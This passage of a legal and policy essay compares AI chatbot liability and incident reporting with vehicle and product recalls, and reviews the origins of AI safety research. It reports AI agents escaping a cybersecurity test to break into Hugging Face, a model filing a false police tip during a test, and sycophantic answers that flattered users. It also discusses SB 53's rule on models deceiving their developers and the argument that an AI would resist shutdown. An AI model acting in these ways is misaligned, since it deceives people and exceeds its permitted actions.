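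A recent proposal in tort scholarship would return to the consumer-expectations idea in section 402A. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected. People who had received an adequate warning wouldn't expect perfection, so one harmful answer wouldn't prove a defect. This avoids punishing good safeguards, but the result depends heavily on what counts as an adequate warning. Chatbot companies already tell users that their products can make mistakes. If that were enough, a single line of small print would excuse almost anything. A general notice about mistakes would not have told the woman stopping her sedative what she needed to know, which was that the chatbot might give her a dangerously fast schedule and that stopping too fast could cause a seizure.

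Risk-utility has its own difficulty, because it is hard to see how a plaintiff could propose an alternative design for something its own makers don't understand. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that developers can't trace a particular answer to a particular line of programming. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why a generative AI system makes the choices it does.

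A plaintiff can show that a different product would have stopped a harmful answer without explaining why the model produced it. The alternative could be an age check, a second model that reviews medical answers, or a rule that sends certain questions to a pharmacist. Sharkey adds that plaintiffs could point to choices developers make in training, such as how they clean the data and test the model. An alternative design is easier to test for a chatbot than for a car like Larsen's Corvair, because an expert with access to the system could run the fatal conversation thousands of times, with and without the safeguard, and count how often the harmful answer appears. Cases will be harder when the only fix is to retrain the model, because the plaintiff has to show that the alternative is safer overall, and retraining can make other answers worse.

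Users also shape what a chatbot does. In one version of the sedative case, the chatbot first gave a safe schedule and the woman got it to give a fast one. Sharkey compares such interactions to *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court considered who had to warn about pumps and turbines that became dangerous when someone later added asbestos parts. The majority thought the equipment makers did and the dissenters thought the parts makers did, but both sides asked who could prevent the harm most cheaply. On that approach, which is also Wentworth's, a court wouldn't have to work out whether the user or the model "caused" the words. It would only have to decide whether the user or the developer was better placed to prevent the injury, and in the woman's case that was surely the developer.

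Some scholars would rather not apply products liability to AI. The law professor Ryan Abbott wants courts to judge an autonomous system by the standard of a reasonable person, because strict liability might discourage companies from replacing human drivers with safer machines. Bryan Choi, another law professor, prefers a standard like the one for medical malpractice, since building AI involves a lot of professional judgment. Sharkey answers Abbott that the dominant test for design defects already weighs risks against benefits much as negligence does. This seems right, but it also means that strict liability for a bad design gives an injured user less than the name suggests. The user's main gain is that the jury considers the product's faults instead of its makers' conduct.

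### Whether a chatbot is a product

None of these tests apply unless the chatbot is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially. It also covers other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in similar ways, but it excludes services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

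Courts have also kept ideas out of products liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A chatbot that plans someone's withdrawal from a sedative seems to resemble both the book and the chart.

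The first important ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to artificial characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Winston & Strawn, she alleged that the characters imitated human mannerisms and that the app didn't confirm users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or give them a way to report problems.

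Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, let the products claims go forward. Her ruling, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treats the app as a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conway reasoned that the conversations may have harmed the boy, but that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure to the app.

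The distinction works well for some of Garcia's complaints. An age check is a feature of the app, and a court can decide whether the app should have had one without judging anything a character said. The distinction works much less well for a wrong answer. The content of the schedule hurt the woman with the sedative, so the company would say she is suing over an idea. Her lawyer would say the app was defective because it lacked a check on medical answers. But a lawyer can describe nearly any bad sentence as the result of a missing filter. The mushroom hunters could have complained that their encyclopedia had no fact-checking, and they would still have lost.

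A better reason to treat her differently is that a publisher prints what an author wrote, while the chatbot company built the machine that wrote the schedule in reply to her question. *Garcia* didn't settle whether this difference is enough. So an ordinary user who got a wrong answer may have a harder case than a family suing over a companion chatbot that had no age check.

The ruling is also a weak precedent. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. In July 2025 Conway refused the company's request for an early appeal. Character.AI then settled in January 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no appeals court will review the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early wins like this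 one might give plaintiffs false hope.

### The ChatGPT cases

The question is now before a California court on a much larger scale. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI asked the state to coordinate their cases with an eighth, *Raine*, so that one judge could handle the shared issues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight involved wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and a bank suing in another case opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court granted it on February 3, 2026, in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which by then covered twelve cases. The coordinated cases are officially named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431.

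There were 33 coordinated suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge of them. Whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central issue. (The name of the proceeding decides nothing. The plaintiffs' first proposal was "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation".)

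The plaintiffs' request describes the alleged defects as features of ChatGPT: it stored intimate details about users in its memory, imitated human empathy, flattered users and affirmed their feelings, pushed them to keep talking, and was available all day and night. They also say OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and didn't warn people about the risks. This closely follows the approach in *Garcia*, since OpenAI could have designed most of these features differently. Sycophancy fits this approach less easily because, although it is a general tendency of the model, it exists only in what the chatbot tells people, so OpenAI can argue that the complaint is really about ideas.

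Other courts might rule first. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a wrongful death suit with similar claims, while the state cases proceed, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over harm to third parties in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a product. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

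### The companies' defenses

OpenAI's filings in California call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review article. That description has some merit, since users don't take anything home, the software runs on the company's computers, and the company can change it at any time. Courts have split over the same argument about social media. In 2023 a California judge threw out a negligent-design claim against Facebook, reasoning that a platform that connects people is more like a service. Later that year a federal judge, also in California, declined to classify the platforms as a whole and asked whether each challenged feature was like a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes this feature-by-feature approach in recent cases and points out that plaintiffs can get quite far with it without establishing that software in general is a product.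 Even a company that eventually wins may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments.

Traynor's reasons for strict liability also seem to fit a chatbot well. Users can't inspect it, the company can anticipate dangers that they can't, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost of an injury widely. Courts treat a doctor's work as a service partly because the doctor exercises judgment about one patient at a time. A chatbot also answers one user at a time, but a single design decision affects all its answers.

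Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less than the amount of argument about it would suggest, at least where the plaintiff can also prove carelessness, because negligence doesn't require a product. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* claims both design defect and failure to warn under strict liability, and claims both again under negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A California plaintiff who can't establish that a chatbot is a product would still lose a valuable advantage, because under *Barker* the maker has to justify the design, while in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless.

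The second defense is free speech. Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to earlier ones that blamed music, films and video games for a death. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* says extensive precedent supports the claim that the First Amendment bars such suits, including some over suicides. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what its characters say. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The free-speech organization FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory.

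FIRE has a point, because people read chatbot answers for information and ideas, and a government ban on chatbots discussing abortion, for example, would look like censorship even if no human had written the words. Plaintiffs can accept this and still argue that requiring age checks, or a crisis line when someone mentions suicide, doesn't punish anyone for an opinion. That argument gets weaker as the proposed safeguard comes closer to dictating what the chatbot says.

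The third defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about you on Facebook, you can sue the user but usually not Facebook. Plaintiffs reply that a chatbot composes its own answers, so nobody else provided the content. An AI company might answer that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt, but that is a fairly broad reading of third-party content, since the words in the ten-day schedule may never have appeared in that order before.

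Plaintiffs can also argue that they are suing over the design, not over anything the company published. This argument has worried internet companies for some time. Sharkey recounts that Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, told the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 that she was worried about products liability, not about losing Section 230's protection against defamation claims.

### Europe's answer

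The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is on the user's device or provided as a service over the internet. The defense that OpenAI has raised in California would therefore fail under the directive. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Like the 1985 directive, it imposes liability without proof of carelessness. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

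A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, and the injured person doesn't have to produce an alternative design. Courts have to consider foreseeable use and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Because the company holds most of the evidence, a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the person shows that a defect is likely. A plaintiff in the United States can also get a company's records, but normally still has to prove the defect.

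But the distinction between products and ideas survives in Europe too. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice got a painful skin reaction. The court held that bad advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product.

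The chatbot's software produced the ten-day schedule, while the newspaper only carried a columnist's mistake about horseradish, so a chatbot company that compared the two would have a weak argument. A European court would probably see the difference, but none has had to decide the point under the new directive.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. Someone in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a company under the directive itself, because an EU directive doesn't directly impose duties on private parties. The old rules continue to govern products placed on the market by then. They may not cover chatbots for long, since a substantial update can count as putting a new product on the market, and companies update their models every few months.

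## Recalls and incident reports, for cars and for AI models

A lawsuit mostly helps the person who got hurt, while a recall is meant to protect everyone else who still has the product. American carmakers have worked under a federal recall law since 1966, and the procedure is fairly settled. The United States has no comparable procedure for chatbots, although an AI company can withdraw a model much faster than a carmaker can repair a car.

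### How a vehicle recall works

A driver whose brakes fail can report it to NHTSA online or by phone. The agency receives more than 45,000 complaints a year, according to Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Carmakers must also send the agency quarterly data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, and its staff search the data for patterns.

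According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, staff decide whether to investigate by considering how often a problem occurs and how severe it could be. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation. If staff see a possible trend, they open a preliminary evaluation, which they try to finish within eight months. A serious case then moves to an engineering analysis, which has a target of 18 months. An investigation can therefore take more than two years even if staff meet both targets.

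The investigators have to decide whether the car has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In the 1970s NHTSA persuaded the courts that to prove such a defect, it only had to show more than a trivial number of failures in a part that matters for safety. It didn't have to show what caused the failures, or that they had injured anyone. In one such case, in 1975, General Motors blamed wheel failures on owners who had overloaded their pickup trucks with heavy campers. The court ruled that a part can be defective even if it fails because owners abuse it, as long as the abuse is foreseeable.

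NHTSA can order a recall, but companies almost always agree to one before it does. Only 38% of vehicle recalls between 2011 and 2015 followed an investigation. Mashaw and Harfst say that the others are voluntary only in the sense that paying taxes is, since the law requires companies to recall vehicles with safety defects even without an order.

Once a company decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to tell NHTSA and explain how it reached that decision. It then has 60 days to write to owners, whom it finds by combining its sales records with state vehicle registrations. The owner pays nothing for the repair or other remedy. In 2015, NHTSA fined manufacturers $470 million for failures in reporting defects and recalls.

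Recalls never expire, but many owners never bring the car in. The completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that get fixed, was about 75% for recalls from 1966 to 1974 in which the manufacturer paid for the repair, but it had dropped to 50% by 1980. More recent averages have mostly been between 60% and 75%, with owners of new cars responding much more often than owners of old ones.

The process can also fail long before anyone sends a letter. General Motors engineers knew for about a decade that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position and disable the air bags. The company did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints and crash reports about the cars but decided not to open an investigation.

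### Household products

The CPSC's deadlines are shorter. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously hazardous defect. A company that isn't sure can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. The commission also treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so a company can't avoid the duty to report by leaving complaints unread. If the company offers to start a recall within 20 working days, CPSC staff generally don't decide whether the product is defective.

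Companies don't always cooperate. In April 2021 the CPSC warned families with small children to stop using a Peloton treadmill model after one of the machines pulled a child underneath and killed him. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. It recalled about 125,000 treadmills a few weeks later, and in 2023 it paid a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting the hazard too late.

CPSC staff told a workshop in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled units, which is similar to the figure for cars. Most of those units were still in warehouses and shops. Among products that consumers had already taken home, the rate was 6%. Sellers usually can't find the owners of a product like a toaster, because there is no register of them like the ones states keep for cars.

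### From setting standards to managing recalls

Congress added recalls to the 1966 Act almost as an afterthought. It mainly wanted NHTSA to write standards that would force carmakers to develop safety technology. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency gradually moved away from writing such standards, largely because of the courts.

A carmaker could challenge a new standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. Judges wanted evidence that the required technology would work on real roads. NHTSA often couldn't supply any, because the standards were meant to make companies build technology that wasn't yet in wide use. It lost six of the ten such cases between 1968 and 1978, including cases over antilock brakes and over air bags and other automatic restraints. Over roughly the same period, it kept winning recall cases. By the mid-1980s the agency had nearly stopped writing important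 standards, while recalls multiplied. Rulemaking revived around 2000, but NHTSA then mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing.

Regulators use recalls for cars that are worse than they should be, and can use standards to make every car better. In a 1988 case, NHTSA wanted General Motors to recall cars that it said tended to lock their rear wheels when drivers braked. The agency couldn't point to a broken part, and the cars turned out to be no worse than comparable cars from other makers. The court said that if NHTSA thought brakes were inadequate across the industry, it had to write a rule.

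Recalls can prevent only a small share of car crashes. In a national survey published in 2008, investigators attributed 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than a defect. Recalls do little about the other crashes, but better standards could have prevented some of them and made others less deadly.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history in Senate testimony, arguing that the data don't show a retreat from rulemaking. Two economists, Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva, estimated that recalling a model cuts its accidents by about 10%. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% figure, because repairing a car can't prevent crashes that its condition didn't cause. Recalled models are presumably worse than average, but they would have to be several times worse to explain a 10% drop. Mashaw and Harfst are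 probably right that the measured benefits of recalls are small, but they may undervalue recalls a little, since the threat of one gives companies a reason to avoid defects.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because of a problem with Autopilot rather than a broken part. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

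NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, and had moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. This is close to the reasoning in *Larsen*, except that the foreseeable event is driver inattention rather than a collision.

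Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It sent the cars a software update that added warnings and suspended Autopilot for drivers who kept ignoring them. Earlier that year Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an update that arrives over the internet. The law makes no exception for such updates. According to an NHTSA notice posted by Safe Home Alabama, the maker's duty is the same whether a problem is "mechanical, electrical, or governed by software".

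Tesla could reach nearly every car this way without asking owners to visit a garage. But a high completion rate doesn't show that the repair works. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The agency aims to finish such inquiries within eight months, and this one ran well past that.

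The recall also fits Mashaw and Harfst's account. NHTSA has no general standard for how a driver-assistance system must keep drivers attentive, so it used a recall to get one company to improve its system.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI started to restore the previous version on April 28 and finished in about a day.

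OpenAI made all the decisions itself. By its own account, the update had done well in tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It changed its mind after seeing users' complaints and reviewing the model's behavior. No law obliged it to report the problem to a regulator or withdraw the update, and it published two quite candid explanations voluntarily.

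The rollback protected people only from future answers, not from a flattering one they had already acted on. If the woman with the sedative had received her ten-day schedule on April 26, she would still have had it on April 30. OpenAI could in principle have searched its records for dangerous conversations and contacted the people in them, much as a carmaker writes to owners of recalled cars. Many users would dislike a company searching their conversations, even for this purpose, but a warning would have helped her far more than the rollback did.

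In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to the old model, and some thought of it as a friend or a partner. They protested so strongly that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

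By then GPT-4o was the model at issue in several of the lawsuits against OpenAI, but the company presented the retirement as an ordinary product decision. Nobody had to determine whether the model was unreasonably dangerous, so the retirement wasn't a recall in the legal sense. Car owners ignore recall letters because a trip to the garage is a nuisance, but people missed GPT-4o for its warmth, which was closely related to the behavior that the plaintiffs blamed. A regulator who wanted to order a recall might have found it hard to remove one and keep the other. Losing the model suddenly could also hurt people who relied on it every day.

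A rollback has the same limitation as a car recall. OpenAI judged the April update against the version before it, and that comparison can't show whether the earlier version, or every chatbot on the market, also flatters people too much. To judge that, someone would have to set a standard for how much flattery is acceptable.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without the developer's help. People also modify these models and post the results under new names. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can delete the original weights and release a better version, but it can't find all the copies or make anyone switch.

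A carmaker can use registration records to notify owners of a recall. For equipment without such records, the manufacturer must notify its distributors and any buyers it knows of, according to an archived NHTSA page. An AI developer could similarly ask the websites that host a model's file, and the cloud companies that run the model for customers, to remove it or post a warning. That might reach most casual users, but it wouldn't reach someone who preferred the unsafe version and had saved a copy, which, unlike a car, would never wear out.

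### Collecting incidents

A recall can't begin until somebody notices the problem. The AI Incident Database is a public archive meant to help developers notice problems that other people have already had. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explains that the database is modeled on aviation, where an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident only makes an accident more likely. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns them, it is an accident. Investigators study both, and McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

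The AI Incident Database copies aviation's archive but lacks the powers that aviation investigators have. Crash investigators can examine the wreckage and question the crew. American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, which gives them some protection from penalties. The AI Incident Database relies on published articles and papers, and its entry numbers had reached 1499 by May 2026. One entry describes a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The database can record harms that make the news, but the woman's seizure almost certainly would not make the news. It also can't show how common a kind of harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

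NHTSA dealt with this problem for automated driving by requiring companies to report crashes. Its June 2021 order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. A company must report a serious crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame. States rely on these reports. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that California would be "left in the dark" about driver-assistance crashes without them, because it had no reporting rule of its own.

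The data have flaws. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learns about crashes that some of its competitors would miss. The order also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

California and the European Union have since passed laws requiring developers of advanced AI models to report incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's requirement is part of its AI Act and covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

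| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | Serious crashes soon after automation was on, whatever the cause | Five days since 2025, originally one | Near misses and many minor crashes |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Injuries from ordinary wrong answers; most near misses |
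| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law | No "undue delay", which a voluntary code spells out as 2 to 15 days | Near misses and less serious injuries |

The woman's seizure would probably count in Europe as serious harm to health, if the company found out about it, but it wouldn't count in California. A California Assembly analysis gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also counts serious injuries, but all the harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Seizures caused by separate bad schedules wouldn't qualify, even if there were a hundred of them.

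SB 53 also gives the public a much smaller role than NHTSA does. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, anyone may report an incident, but the state is required to review only those reports that come from developers. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies.

The law has had trouble even with the dangers it was written for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A state official told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

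Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm of a specified kind. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company often can't know all this until it has investigated, but reports are meant to get the facts out early. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks.

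This is a better test, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgment. NHTSA's 30-second rule is cruder but easier to enforce, because a company can check it without deciding what the crash means. At least some observers and companies agree that California's law needs improvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wants it strengthened. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say the state has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

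### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the site had given no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data, among other things, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

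The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks after the test. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In aviation terms this was an incident, not an accident. The tip wasted nobody's time, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. None of the AI reporting duties clearly covers it. Nobody was hurt, so it isn't a serious incident under the EU's definition. It doesn't fit SB 53's deception category because the model deceived the police, not its developer. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line, so the law may not have covered this model. The AI Incident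 Database could add the case only after Anthropic had disclosed it and newspapers had written about it.

A rule like NHTSA's would have covered the tip if it required companies to report whenever a model under test sends something to a real outside organization. But the deadline would have helped only if Anthropic had noticed the tip. A complaint system wouldn't have worked, since the police didn't know they had anything to complain about, and the evidence that the tip came from an AI was in Anthropic's records. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that rarely checks its records will face few deadlines. The CPSC's reasonable-care rule is stricter. Under a similar rule, the reporting period would have started when Anthropic should have found the tip, even if it hadn't yet looked.

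## How AI safety came to centre on catastrophe and security

California's SB 53 requires an AI company to report a model that deceives the company in a sufficiently dangerous way, even if nobody is hurt. The company does not have to report that a patient had a seizure after the model gave a wrong answer about a drug. These priorities are much older than the law. They come from a research field whose founders were asking whether machines might wipe out humanity long before hundreds of millions of people used chatbots.

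### Where the subject came from

AI safety grew largely out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Yudkowsky wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself, gets better at redesigning itself, and soon far surpasses human intelligence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit these writings and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

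In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without hating anyone, it has a reason to take whatever resources it can and to stop people from interfering, because it can make more paperclips with more resources and none if somebody switches it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. This is an unusual case for product safety, because the machine does exactly what its maker asked and most of the people it kills are not customers.

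*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to fears of extinction, research on fair machine learning to fears of inequality, and research on robots and automated vehicles to fears of accidents. The researchers concerned with accidents drew on ergonomics, accident analysis and the aerospace industry's habit of verifying everything. So the AI researchers with the closest ties to Haddon's kind of work mostly didn't call their subject AI safety.

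Much of the money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members look for the causes where a donation does the most good. They began with causes such as malaria nets and took up AI risk earlier than other donors. When Transformer added up the grants of the best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field depend on donors like Coefficient Giving.

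Some researchers published on LessWrong, an online forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Others joined companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, which offered more computing power than a university and, for some years, plenty of freedom.

### How the field reproduces itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, studied these circles in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how the AI safety community keeps itself going, so they analyzed four places where its members do their work:

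- online community-building, which includes both web forums and career advice
- forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when
- research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student ends up at a tech company building language models and spends evenings reading papers recommended on the forums. They also describe a surge in funding in 2022 from the Future Fund, the grant-maker attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt within the year, but by then the ideas had reached a much wider public.

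None of the four channels routinely brings in people hurt by an AI product. Forecasters and prize committees can choose which dangers to think about, whereas NHTSA's staff have to read drivers' complaints even if the subject doesn't interest them.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighboring communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed or self-reinforcing than, say, research on algorithmic bias. Evidence that people came to believe a claim on a forum also doesn't show that the claim is false.

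### The argument for putting catastrophe first

People in the field have a serious argument for prioritising catastrophe. An AI catastrophe could hurt far more people than any ordinary product does, and the damage might be permanent. Few people outside the field are working to prevent one, and those in it can't rely on learning from a first disaster.

The point about scale is a version of Learned Hand's P × L with an enormous L. Suppose a research project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and far more if future generations count.

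Critics object that the "one in a million" has no evidence behind it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list a similar complaint, that alignment researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, among those that AI ethics and AI alignment researchers make about each other, though they warn that the picture of two camps is a caricature. If the true figure is one in a billion, the project saves eight lives in expectation, and a decent check on drug schedules might do better. Testers can estimate how often a chatbot gives a dangerous schedule by running 10,000 conversations, but they can't use repeated trials to estimate the chance that a civilization suffers a catastrophe.

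The usual reply is that an unknown probability isn't necessarily small, and that people who call the danger negligible are guessing too. Their guess has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though that was very far from extinction. So it seems reasonable to spend a lot on preventing catastrophe, but multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the harm it would do can't show that this is the best use of the money.

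Permanence matters because recalls depend on early victims, and after an extinction nobody would be left to investigate. A critic can answer that the death of Megan Garcia's son is also permanent. The usual response is that his death, terrible as it is, still leaves other people able to prevent the next one. This difference is real, but it applies only to extinction and permanent loss of control. Humanity as a whole could recover from much of what the field calls catastrophic. If a cyberattack kills 50 people, their deaths are no more permanent than those of 50 people in different towns who followed bad medical advice.

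Neglect was another factor. For years the field's members were right that almost nobody else cared. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". But applications to MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. Some AI ethics researchers now think that the neglected harms are those already happening. In Bristow and colleagues' account, they accuse the alignment side of drawing money and regulators' attention away from these harms, though some alignment researchers deny that the imbalance exists.

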